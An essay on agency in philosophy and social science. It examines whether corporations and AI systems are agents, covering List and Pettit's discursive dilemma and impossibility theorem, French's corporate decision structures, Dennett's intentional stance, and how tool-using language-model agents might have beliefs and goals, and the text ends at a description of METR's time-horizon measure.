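# Corporations and AI Systems as New Agents in Social Life

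## What makes something an agent in its own right

In philosophy and the social sciences, an agent is something that has goals and a view of how the world is, and acts on both. Adult humans are the standard case, and most moral and legal thinking has treated them as the only agents with much power. Many philosophers now hold that some organised groups, such as firms, courts, churches and states, are also agents, distinct from their members. They call this group agency. More recently, engineers have built AI systems that pursue goals with little human direction in cars, drones, finance and medicine.

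The philosopher Christian List claims in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the powerful agents who make high-stakes decisions may increasingly include non-human ones, both corporate and artificial. A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously affect people's lives, liberty, health or livelihood, as when a state goes to war or a medical system chooses a treatment. For corporations, mostly the theory is new, since states and trading companies have made such decisions for centuries.

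For the claim to hold of an entity, the entity must be an agent, have agency distinct from that of the humans behind it, and have power. An entity can easily meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A hurricane does enormous damage but is not an agent. A cat is an agent but has no power over decisions such as who gets a mortgage. A drone controlled by a remote pilot can kill, but the pilot makes the decisions. List also sets aside robotic floor cleaners and automated trains in tunnels, whose narrow abilities or closed surroundings keep the risks familiar, and he grants that some of the weaker AI systems may be no more than advanced tools.

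### Three conditions

List builds on an old idea, which he traces to David Hume, that an agent acts from beliefs and desires together. He counts as an intentional agent any entity that meets at least these conditions:

- it has representational states, which stand for how things are and so do the work of beliefs;
- it has motivational states, which set goals and so do the work of desires;
- it can act on its surroundings on the strength of both.

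("Intentional" is a term of art here. It refers to the way a belief or a desire is about something, and an intentional agent need not deliberate.)

In List's example, someone wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there. If she had believed the tea had run out, she might have gone to the shop instead, and if she had wanted to sleep, she would not have gone for tea at all. Her action depends on both the belief and the desire, and citing them shows why it made sense as well as what caused it.

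The definition doesn't mention language, emotion or a brain. List can leave them out because he takes a functionalist view of agency, in which a belief is any state that plays the role of a belief. Brain cells might play that role, and so might circuits or an office full of people following procedures. This view sets a low bar for agency. A thermostat, for example, has a part that tracks the temperature, a setting, and a switch that turns on the boiler when the room is colder than the setting. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a representational state, and therefore about whether the thermostat has beliefs and goals.

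### The intentional stance and the realist's reply

*True Believers*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means calculating its behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming it will work as its makers intended, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, that assumption fails and only the physical stance will work. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as rational, working out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and expecting it to act on those beliefs to further those wants. Dennett holds that being a believer in the fullest sense is nothing more than being reliably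 predictable in this way across a great deal of one's behaviour.

Dennett considers the objection that this standard would make everything an agent, and takes the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett answers that we learn nothing this way, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit.

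Robert Nozick objected to Dennett's view by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the particles up. They would not need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat, so human agency seems to depend on the observer's ignorance. Dennett denies this, arguing that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict how his fingers will move on the telephone dial. But countless other motions, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians who failed to see this would have missed a real pattern.

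Dennett calls himself both a mild realist and an interpretationist. His realism is mild in that he thinks there may be no fact, in cases such as self-deception, about exactly what the person believes. List classes Dennett's view as interpretivism and prefers a stronger realism. For List, an agent is something that satisfies the three conditions, and success in predicting it from the intentional stance is good but not conclusive evidence that it does. Dennett's explanation starts with a system that the intentional strategy predicts. He then interprets some of its internal states as representations, and holds that only their role in regulating such a system could make them representations. For List, having the right states is what makes an entity an agent, whether or not anyone can interpret it.

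An audience can predict a ventriloquist's dummy's next remark quite well by treating the dummy as vain and rude, though the performer makes every decision. On Dennett's view, the dummy is still not the agent, because treating the performer as the agent predicts far more. A realist can say more bluntly that the dummy has no states of the right kind. Much scepticism about corporate agency treats the company as the dummy and its managers as the performer.

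List thinks that the choice between the realist and interpretivist readings makes little difference to his claim, because there is a good case on either for counting sophisticated AI systems and suitably organised groups as agents. That seems too quick, because a realist has to examine a system's internal workings, which can overturn the evidence from prediction. Interpretivists disagree about whether to examine them. Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, rejects the version of interpretivism that treats an organisation as a black box, and argues that the main evidence for what a collective believes or intends should come from the mental states of the members involved in its internal processes. If Corver is right, realists and interpretivists will use much the same evidence, such as minutes of meetings and members' accounts of what they thought they were voting for.

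### What intentional agency leaves open

An intentional agent acts on beliefs and desires, as a cat does when it hunts, but it may lack nearly everything else that people associate with persons. A moral agent must also be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to that judgment, which a cat cannot do.

Legal personhood is the standing to hold rights and duties. The law confers it, and it does not closely match either kind of agency. A shell company with no staff and no business can be a legal person, though nothing in it believes or wants anything. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, also separates this standing from legal agency, the ability to create, alter or end rights and duties by acting. Newborn babies, for example, are legal persons but cannot sign a lease.

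List thinks that cats have phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, and that firms do not, but that a firm can still be an agent, even a moral one. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez, as Fourie reports, argues that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in conscious minds. A group has them only "as if", either by analogy with a person or because someone has prescribed, often by law, that others treat the group as having them. If Velasquez is right, then on the realist reading a firm does not meet the conditions for agency, however well the intentional stance predicts its behavior, and neither does any AI system without subjective experience. List's claim therefore depends on functionalism about belief and desire, or something close to it.

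Fourie's typology, published in August 2026, classifies agents by whether their agency is moral or legal in nature, whether an individual or a collective exercises it (the mode), and whether its bearer is a human being or something else (the locus). These distinctions combine into eight types, which Fourie sorts by how widely people accept them.

| Nature | Mode | Locus | Example | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
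| Moral | Individual | Human | An adult human being | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult who signs contracts | Conventional |
| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A corporation that sues and owns property | Conventional |
| Moral | Collective | Human | A nation answerable for past atrocities | Contested |
| Legal | Collective | Human | A people liable for reparations | Contested |
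| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A corporation with moral duties of its own | Contested |
| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An animal, or an AI system liable in its own name | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system that is a moral agent | Controversial |

The corporation appears twice in Fourie's typology, once as a largely uncontroversial agent and once as a controversial one. A single AI system appears only in the controversial rows. But the typology has no row for intentional agency on its own. Fourie puts intention at the core of moral agency, so a creature that acts on beliefs and desires, but neither judges its own conduct nor exercises legal powers, has no natural place in the table. Cats are such creatures, and many AI systems could be similar. Fourie describes List's work as concerned primarily with moral agency, but List's definition of an agent contains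 nothing moral, and a powerful agent that could not tell right from wrong would still support his claim.

### A thermostat, a crowd, a strike and a firm

The thermostat comes closest to meeting the conditions by accident. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but he points out how little they amount to. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about its inner states ties them to heat in particular. He then imagines giving it an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose the boiler fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device suits fewer other jobs and it becomes more natural to say that its states are about the temperature of this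 room, but Dennett finds no point at which real representation begins.

Even if the scale is continuous, we can ask when it becomes useful to attribute beliefs to something. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a test, which is whether attributing beliefs captures a pattern that a mechanical account misses. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single physiological account is likely to cover exactly those cases. Saying that the animal does what it thinks will get it food captures what they have in common. One short mechanical account covers everything an ordinary thermostat does, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. Philip Pettit, who developed the theory of group agents with List, makes a related demand of groups. The first requirement in his *Five elements of group agency* (2023) is that a group agent's organisation should let it act flexibly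 across varied scenarios.

The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are all agents, but the crowd they form is not. Each pedestrian has a destination, but the crowd as a whole has none, and no process pools what the pedestrians know or directs them towards anything. A crowd can block a road or crush someone, but having such effects does not make it an agent. As List says, ascribing agency to the crowd brings no explanatory benefit, because an explanation of what the individual pedestrians do already explains what the crowd does.

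A strike is a harder case, but it is joint action, in which several agents do something together without forming a further agent. List holds that the agents are the individual workers, and he says the same of villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. The strikers seem at first to qualify as an agent because they want higher pay, believe the employer will give way, and coordinate a stoppage on that basis. But each worker holds these desires and beliefs individually, even if each also believes that the others will stay out. If the employer makes a new offer during a strike with no organisation behind it, each worker has to decide whether to go back, and nothing settles what the strikers as a group now think.

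Michael Bratman's account of shared agency, which Fourie summarises, fits the strike well. On this account, people act together when their individual plans interlock in the right way, without needing a group mind. Margaret Gilbert would draw the line elsewhere, because she argues that a joint commitment creates a plural subject distinct from the individuals who enter it. Many strikes are also backed by a trade union. A union with a rulebook, a ballot and an executive that can accept or refuse the offer looks much more like an agent than the people on the picket line do, so one industrial dispute may involve both joint action and a group agent. The two are compatible, and an organised group often relies on joint action by its members to get anything done.

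Unlike the unorganised strikers, a firm has what the philosopher Peter French called a corporate internal decision structure, which is an organisational chart together with rules that turn the acts of particular people into a decision of the company. This structure provides candidates for each of the conditions. Accounts and forecasts that the board has adopted represent how things stand, budgets and targets set goals, and staff with the authority to hire, buy and sign carry the goals out. The firm also has a procedure for answering new offers. Its members may disagree bitterly about the answer, but on List's view that does not count against the firm's agency, so long as one still needs to treat it as an agent to explain what it does overall.

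That "need" is central to his argument for realism about groups. He says social scientists cannot make sense of how certain organisations behave without ascribing agency to them. Economists model firms as rational actors, and a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of self-interested rationality better than any human does. Scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. If a science cannot explain something without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property, much as physics gives us reason to believe in electromagnetic fields.

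The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that treating a group as an agent is useful to saying that it is indispensable. Macroeconomists often model all the households in a country as one rational household without concluding that the households form an agent. A sceptic can say that the rational firm is the same sort of convenience. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) argues similarly that List and Pettit's case for group agents is merely pragmatic or habitual, and that what looks like a group acting is the synchronised behaviour of interdependent individuals. This reply needs little further argument in the case of the strike, but it needs more in the case of the firm, because the firm's rules might commit it to a judgment that most of its members reject. A description of what the members think would then no longer show what the firm will do.

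## How an organisation becomes an agent distinct from its members

Peter French's "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) is a well-known early argument that a company's rules can produce decisions that belong to the company itself. French argued that a company's internal decision structure needs both an organisation chart and recognition rules, which determine which acts by office-holders count as the company's own. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a rule that a board vote needs a quorum. Others come from company policy, and French thought an act had to fit that policy to count as done for the company's reasons.

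Suppose three directors vote to close a plant. One has studied the accounts, another has a grudge against the plant's manager, and the third always votes with the chair. If the meeting has a quorum and the company has a policy of leaving loss-making businesses, their vote counts as the company's decision, and the company's reason is that the plant loses money, even though only one director voted for that reason. If the three had instead agreed to the closure over dinner, the company would not have made a decision. On French's view, the vote can be truly described both as the acts of three people with their own motives and as the act of a company with its own reason.

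French's 1984 book, *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*, distinguishes aggregates from conglomerates. An aggregate, such as a crowd, is just the people in it, so it becomes a different crowd when those people change. A conglomerate, such as a company, can remain the same company even when all its members are replaced. Conglomerates also have decision procedures, defined roles, and stricter standards of conduct than those that apply outside them.

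Critics objected that organisation charts seldom show how companies actually make decisions. French could accept much of this, because an unwritten rule that nothing happens until the founder agrees is still a rule. A harder problem is that a rule can label something a group's opinion without the group having one. If a village adopted a rule that the direction of the church weathervane counted as its opinion about the harvest, nobody would conclude that the village had an opinion. Where the recognition rule is a simple majority vote, "the board has decided" may only be short for "most of the directors have decided". A clearer sign that a group has a view of its own would be that its view differed from the majority's.

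### Three judges and a contract

Legal scholars found cases of this kind in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q). Each judge reasons correctly from his or her own view of the facts.

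| | p: valid contract | q: he broke it | p and q: liable | Not both: not liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |

A court that voted on every question would find that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. No individual judge holds this inconsistent set of views. The inconsistency arises because each of the first two findings has majority support, but only Judge 1 accepts both.

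Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit prefer "discursive dilemma", because any group that answers connected questions by majority vote can run into it. The questions can come up at different meetings. In one of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it has also ruled out borrowing, it has to make those cuts to be consistent with its earlier votes, whatever most members now think.

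The dilemma matters for agency because an agent acts on its beliefs about the world. A court that accepted every judgment in the bottom row could not act on all of them, since its findings on the contract require it to award damages and its finding on liability requires it not to.

### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is only one way to turn members' judgments into a group judgment. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always avoid the problem while meeting all of the following conditions.

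- **Universal domain.** The procedure gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which judgments. If two judges swapped all their opinions, the court's judgments would stay the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.
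- **Rational group judgments.** The group's judgments are complete, meaning that for every proposition at issue the group accepts either it or its negation. They are consistent, meaning that it never accepts both. They are also deductively closed, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows, among the propositions at issue, from those it already accepts.

List and Pettit require deductive closure because they define consistency narrowly, as never accepting both a proposition and its negation. By that definition, someone could consistently accept p, q, and "not both p and q". Adding closure rules this out, because anyone who accepts p and accepts q must also accept "p and q", which directly contradicts "not both p and q".

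The table of judges is enough to prove the theorem for three people. Each judge's opinions are rational, so universal domain requires the procedure to give a result for them. Judges 1 and 2 accept p, Judges 1 and 3 accept q, and Judges 2 and 3 accept "not both". By systematicity, the court's answer on each proposition can depend only on who accepts it, and anonymity narrows this to how many accept it. Since each has exactly two supporters, the court must either accept all three or reject all three.

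If the court accepts p, q and "not both", then by closure it must also accept "p and q", which contradicts "not both". If it rejects all three, then by completeness it must accept "p and q", because it has rejected "not both". By closure it must then accept p, which it has also rejected. Either way, the court breaks one of the conditions.

The proof does not depend on majority voting, so it applies equally to a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule, and even a rule under which the group accepts whatever a minority accepts. It also extends to five judges or any larger odd number. Each added pair consists of one judge who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both, so p, q and "not both" each gain one supporter. For an even number, List and Pettit arrange the opinions so that exactly half the members accept "p and q" and half accept "not both". The group must then treat a proposition and its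 negation alike, which is impossible if its judgments are complete and consistent. Later theorems drop the requirement that all members count equally and show that, under otherwise similar conditions, the only possible procedures are dictatorships, in which one member's judgments always become the group's.

Systematicity, which requires a group to settle every question by the same method, is the condition most open to doubt, and List and Pettit concede that it is demanding. A defendant's liability depends on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, so it seems odd to insist that a court decide liability by the same method as the other two questions. Many real procedures use different methods for different questions.

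### Ways out, and what each one costs

In premise-based voting, the judges vote only on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it, and the court draws its conclusion from those votes. Judges 1 and 2 find that there was a contract, Judges 1 and 3 find that he breached it, and the court holds him liable, although two of its three members think he is not. If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant wins, but the court cannot explain why, because a majority believes there was a contract and a majority believes he breached it.

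Premise-based voting is one example of a wider strategy of settling some questions first and letting those answers determine the rest. A group does this whenever it treats its past decisions as binding. The judges' votes below are the same as before, and only the questions they settle by voting change.

| The judges vote on | Contract | Breach | Liable | Majority overruled on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
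| contract and breach | yes | yes | yes (follows) | liability |
| contract and liability | yes | no (follows) | no | breach |
| breach and liability | no (follows) | yes | no | contract |

Each choice gives the court a consistent set of judgments but overrules one of its majorities. A chair who knows how the members lean can therefore decide the outcome by choosing what they vote on, so a consistent group view may depend a good deal on one person. Logic also doesn't determine which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. For example, a judge who is sure that the defendant should go free may treat that as a reason to doubt that there was a breach.

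A group can also stay consistent by giving up other conditions. If Judge 2's opinions always stand as the court's, the court will be consistent but will lose anonymity. List and Pettit see a milder form of this in companies, where directors are responsible for keeping the company's commitments coherent, though shareholders can revolt. A group can instead give up completeness and hold a view only when a large enough share of members agree. To guarantee consistency on three connected questions, that share has to be more than two-thirds, which in a court of three means all the judges. The judges in the table don't all agree on any question, so their court would have no view on any of them.

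Discussion can also help. Majority voting works if an odd number of members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The three judges cannot be ordered this way. But if Judge 3 came to doubt the breach as well as the contract, the order 1, 2, 3 would work, and the majority would agree with Judge 2, in the middle, on every point: a valid contract, no breach and no liability. This approach relaxes universal domain, because it offers no remedy when discussion leaves the members as far apart as before.

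Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, notes that on Pettit's theory a set of individuals becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason together as a group. This raises a puzzle, because only agents can undertake something, and the group is not yet an agent. One possible answer is that the founders take this step through joint action. Each of them agrees, as an individual, to treat the results of a certain procedure as binding on what they do together. The group can make its first decision only once enough people keep to the agreement.

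### A view that no member holds

At least one judge in the court agrees with the verdict, but a group can also reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit give the example of a worker-owned firm in which three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. The workers agree that the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the device would work, and each of them could bear the loss. The first worker doubts that the device would work, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third doubts that the loss is bearable, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise still passes by two votes to one, so the firm will buy the device if it uses premise-based voting.

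List and Pettit hold that the firm's judgment still depends on its members, though it may seem entirely independent of them. In their view, a group's attitudes supervene on what its members contribute, so the group cannot come to a different view unless something about the members differs too. The members' opinions still settle the group's opinion, but not question by question.

Under premise-based voting, the court in the table finds the defendant liable, though only Judge 1 personally thinks the defendant is liable. Suppose that in a second court all three judges accept that there was a contract, but only Judge 1 accepts that it was breached. Their opinions about liability are the same as in the first court, but under the same procedure this court finds the defendant not liable. So nobody can work out the court's view on liability from the judges' views on liability alone, though anyone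 who knows their views on the contract and the breach can. In a passage from their later book *Group Agency* (2011) that Spiegel quotes, List and Pettit call the group's attitude autonomous for both reasons.

Two courts whose judges hold the same views, judge for judge, can still reach different verdicts if one votes on the premises and the other votes on liability. The group's view therefore depends on the procedure as well as on the members' opinions about the case. It also depends on whatever keeps the procedure in force, such as the judges' readiness to sign an order they privately think wrong. All of this is still a matter of what people think and do, so group agency of this kind requires no mysterious collective spirit. But much of the difference between the group's view and its members' views comes from the group's rules.

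### What the theorem leaves unproved

The theorem proves that a group cannot guarantee rational judgments on connected questions by a method that treats all its members and all the questions alike. A group whose judgments stay consistent across many connected decisions must therefore be doing something other than adding up votes one question at a time. *Group Agency* goes further and claims that such a group "has to develop a mind of its own". That conclusion needs further argument, because the theorem is about voting rules and does not prove that any group is an agent.

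A group needs more than premise-based voting to be an agent, since even a spreadsheet can carry out that procedure. Three strangers might serve on a panel for one afternoon, vote this way, reach a verdict that two of them reject, and never meet again. The panel would have something like a belief, because its verdict would be consistent with the premises it accepted. But it would lack most of what an agent needs, including lasting goals and a way to respond if the verdict turned out badly.

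A group can also be consistent without having a view distinct from its members' views. A company in which the founder decides everything avoids the dilemma completely, because its opinions are simply the founder's. The view that companies are ventriloquists' dummies is correct about this kind of company. The chapter *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014) argues that people who want a rational group have to give it an identity and integrity of its own, but this is too strong if one member's identity is enough. The case for a distinct agent is stronger where the rules combine many people's views and the group keeps to the results, acts on them and corrects them over time.

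The theorem defeats one common argument against group agents, that statements about what a group believes must be shorthand for what most of its members believe. In the workers' firm, reading the group's belief this way would misdescribe the view of every member.

### The argument from indispensability

List uses two premises to argue from coherent group judgments to real group agents. The first is that we cannot explain how certain organised collectives behave without ascribing agency to them. The second is that we are provisionally justified in treating a property as real if such an explanation requires it.

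The claim about collectives depends partly on how firms and states behave and partly on what social scientists should accept as a good explanation. The link between explanation and reality comes from a broader philosophical principle, the "naturalistic ontological attitude", which holds that we should look to our best scientific theories to find out what exists. The justification is only provisional because a better theory may come along, or we may have some special reason to distrust the present one.

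The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and most of the dispute is about whether ascribing agency is indispensable. The discursive dilemma is better evidence that it is than the fact that economists model firms as rational actors. An observer who polled the workers on the pay sacrifice would find nobody in favour and wrongly predict that the firm will not buy the device.

But a better-informed observer could ask the workers about the danger, the device and the loss, learn the voting rule, and predict the purchase correctly without attributing any beliefs to the firm. The dilemma refutes individualists who consider only members' opinions on the final question, but not those who also consider members' other opinions and the rules.

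List's argument against the careful individualist has to rely on patterns that persist while the individuals change. Suppose the court has held for thirty years that an unsigned letter can form a valid contract. Lawyers advise their clients on that basis, and the court keeps to it after every judge who first voted for it has retired. Other judges, with other motives, could have reached the same position through countless combinations of votes, and the court would then have treated letters in the same way. These histories all share the fact that the court regards such letters as contracts, much as Dennett's stockbroker places the same order however his fingers move on the dial. An account of each judge's opinions could still explain each ruling, but it would miss why the rulings form a series.

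How much the example proves depends on what "indispensable" means. If it means that nobody could explain the court's rulings from facts about individuals and rules, the example does not come close to proving it. If it means that such an explanation would leave out patterns that lawyers and social scientists have good reason to study, the claim is plausible for long-lived groups that keep their commitments consistent, but much less plausible for the one-afternoon panel.

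### Do only individuals act?

Manuel Velasquez would reject the argument at a more basic level, because he thinks a corporation's acts never originate in the corporation itself. In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, Velasquez (1983) argues that an act originates in the agent who formed the intention to bring it about and carried out that intention through bodily movements under his or her direct control. A corporation has no mind to form the intention and no body to move, so its acts must originate in the human beings who make it up. Velasquez is arguing about moral responsibility, but if he is right about where acts originate, agency also always belongs to a person.

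A company can't sign a cheque unless somebody's hand moves. French accounts for this by saying that the hand movement can be the treasurer's act and, under another description, the company's payment of a debt. This helps little if the company has no intention for the second description to refer to, so whether a company can act depends more on whether it can have intentions than on whether it has a body.

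The workers' firm is a problem for Velasquez. Whoever orders the safety device intends to order it, but the plan to give up the pay rise for safety came from the voting procedure, since every worker judged it a mistake. Velasquez can reply that each worker also intended to go along with whatever the procedure produced, and that this intention and the purchase are enough to account for the act's origin. This explains why the workers obeyed the result, but not why the result was to buy the device. To explain that, we need the firm's judgments on the danger, the device and the loss. A functionalist about belief and desire can say that these judgments function as a mind. Velasquez will not accept that, because he ties intention to conscious minds, and the voting procedure gives him no independent reason to change his view.

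The philosopher Kirk Ludwig holds that group action is the action of many individuals and does not require a group agent. When four people push a car up a hill, they perform one action with four agents, and the group is not a fifth. Strudler, who is sceptical of corporate moral agency, summarises a 2007 article by Ludwig as holding that we have no theoretical reason to posit an entity beyond a corporation's individual members.

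This seems right about the car, which is a case of joint action. It fits large companies less well, because it is not obvious who the many individuals are. Pettit observes in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation* that what a club does, we can say its members do. A corporation's directors govern it, its shareholders invest in it, and its managers and workers draw pay from it, so we cannot equate what it does with what any one class of members does. Ludwig can reply that all these people contribute to what the company does in different roles, and that the roles exist because people accept them. His account has more difficulty when a company keeps a promise made before any of its present members joined. They can keep it only because they recognise that the company made it, which is hard to explain without treating the company as the one that promised. An individualist can still describe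 the promise as a rule that successive people accept.

Spiegel's case against group agents starts from the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's account of human evolution. In this account, early humans about two million years ago had to hunt together or starve, so they learned to pursue goals jointly with partners they knew. About 150,000 years ago, as groups became too large for everyone to know each other, people came to rely on norms that everyone in the group knew and expected everyone else to know. On Spiegel's reading, only the individuals have intentions at each stage, and "we" is a convenient way of talking about them.

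Tomasello's account may well be right about how people became able to cooperate, but it explains less about courts and companies. List would agree that a hunting party is not an agent distinct from its members, and a tribe's norms differ from a procedure that produces new decisions when circumstances change. Individuals' evolved capacities could have enabled them to build group agents.

Spiegel objects more directly to how List and Pettit use the impossibility theorem. When aggregation fails, she says, they introduce a group mind to repair it, although they could just as well conclude that the individuals have failed to form a group, or that the members simply assent to whatever results. In her view, saying that the group's attitudes supervene on the members' attitudes adds nothing, because it assumes that the group has attitudes. She would rather researchers relaxed the theorem's conditions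 until aggregation succeeds.

She is right that neither the theorem nor supervenience shows that group attitudes exist, but her alternatives are weaker. Courts and companies do reach coherent decisions, so we can't say that their members have failed to form a group. And relaxing the conditions is compatible with an autonomous group view. When List and Pettit relax systematicity, they get premise-based voting, the same procedure by which the workers' firm reaches a judgment that no worker shares. The workers may assent to that judgment by agreeing to abide by it, but they don't believe it.

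Spiegel also doubts the comparison between a group's relation to its members and a mind's relation to its brain, because we have reasons, independent of any theory, to believe in human minds, and no similar reasons in the case of groups. This is a fair objection to arguments that rely on the comparison alone, but List's indispensability argument rests on what social scientists need in order to explain organisations.

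She compares groups to gases instead. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas more briefly than an account of its particles would, but physicists can derive them from the particles' statistical behaviour. In the same way, she suggests, researchers may one day use AI to describe what groups do in terms of their members alone. Physicists who explain a gas's temperature by the motion of its particles have found out what that temperature consists in, and the gas still has it. Likewise, if the researchers succeed, a complete account of what the judges thought, what rules they followed and who signed the order could tell us what the court's belief in the contract consists in, and the court would still have ruled on the basis of that belief.

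## Whether AI systems are agents

Sceptics about group agency try to explain a firm's actions in terms of the people in it. An AI system has no members, so sceptics about AI agency appeal to its software instead. On this view, a computer carries out a long calculation, and "belief" and "goal" are convenient names for parts of it. To judge whether this explanation is enough, we need to know roughly how the software works.

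### From a language model to an AI agent

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with settings called weights. Engineers train it by adjusting the weights until it predicts well how a text continues. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process by itself only produces text.

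Suppose a company wants the model to repair a fault in its booking software. An engineer writes instructions describing the fault and what would count as a repair, and these become the start of the text the model works from. The instructions also list some tools, such as commands for opening files and running tests. The model can use a tool only by producing a request in an agreed format. An ordinary program, called a scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the text.

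The model might start by requesting the file that contains the error. The scaffold adds the file's contents to the text and runs the model again. The model then produces a changed line and a request to run the tests. Two tests fail, the scaffold adds that result, and the model's next request responds to it. This loop continues until the model reports that the work is finished or the run reaches a limit. The growing text works as a short-term memory. The weights normally stay fixed during a run, so anything meant to last until the next run must be saved elsewhere, such as in a file of notes.

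The term "AI agent" now usually means a model connected to tools and designed to act across many steps, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes it. Engineers also use "agent" much more loosely. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* quotes the standard textbook by Russell and Norvig, which in 1995 applied the word to anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat meets that definition, so calling an AI system an agent doesn't settle whether it has beliefs and goals.

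### Representing the world

An AI agent's statements are poor evidence of what it believes, because the same model may give different users opposite answers. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) considers the objection that a language model is only a "stochastic parrot", whose outputs fit its inputs statistically without reflecting any stable internal state. To answer this objection, one would have to find an internal state that tracks some feature of the world, stays the same when a question is reworded, and affects what the system does.

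Training could produce such states even though it rewards only prediction. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom List cites, point out that many tasks lead people to form accurate beliefs, such as working out how to get from Prague to Toronto. An accurate representation of the world could similarly help a model predict text. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

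Some of the evidence comes from looking inside the models. In a 2023 study that List describes, Gurnee and Tegmark used data about places, historical figures and news headlines. They found representations of space and time that held up when the prompts varied and that covered cities and landmarks in a unified way. They also found individual neurons that reliably encoded coordinates. This is good evidence that the models contain this information in a stable form, but weaker evidence that they use it. A stronger test would be to alter a model's internal state and see whether its answers about routes and distances change to match.

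The anthropologist Paul Kockelman objects that a language model has access only to relations between words. Timaite and Castelle report his view that the model's relation to reality is equally tenuous whether its output is right or wrong, and that only its users call some outputs perceptions and others hallucinations. But they note that he is discussing models without software that brings in outside material. An AI agent has such software. In the booking example, the test results depend on what the code does, and the agent's next step depends on those results. The case for representational states is therefore stronger for an AI agent than for a language model on its own.

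### Having goals

An AI agent has a goal only if something in the system steers its behaviour towards a result despite obstacles. An instruction alone isn't enough. A sign reading "keep shut" doesn't give a door a goal, because nothing in the door responds to it. One could test whether an agent has a goal by blocking its usual route to the result to see whether it finds another, and then by providing the result by other means to see whether it stops. If an agent told to repair booking software kept editing it after the fault was gone, it would be following a routine rather than pursuing a repair.

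Desires can also take the form of a ranking, which has to be coherent. If a model chooses outcome A over B, and B over C, it should choose A over C. An experimenter could offer many such pairs, look for cycles, and repeat the questions with the options in a different order. If the model's choices depend on which option comes first, they don't express a ranking of outcomes. People sometimes fail tests like this, so an occasional cycle shouldn't rule a model out as an agent. Passing is also limited evidence, because a model trained on human writing might answer a questionnaire as a consistent person would but behave quite differently when it has tools. A model's behavior over a long task is better evidence of its goals.

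Some philosophers think that something is an agent only if its goals are its own. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a symposium at which Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agents pursue their own ends, whereas AI systems pursue ends that people assign them. Jeff Sebo warned there against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whose own goals come partly from biology and upbringing. A locksmith may open a door only because a customer asked her to, but opening it is still her goal while she works.

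The locksmith could have refused, though, because she has other goals to weigh against the request. The difference seems to be in how rich an agent's goals are. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) offer a way to describe it using seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A system can have each to a different degree, and a sponge larva or a robotic vacuum cleaner has low levels overall. Today's AI agents form plans and sub-goals, but people still mostly set the agents' final goals.

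### Acting, and for how long

The remaining condition is the easiest to satisfy, because tools let an AI agent act on its surroundings. Agents vary enormously in how much they can do without help. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on software, machine-learning and cyber-security tasks, and runs each AI agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes the experts. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

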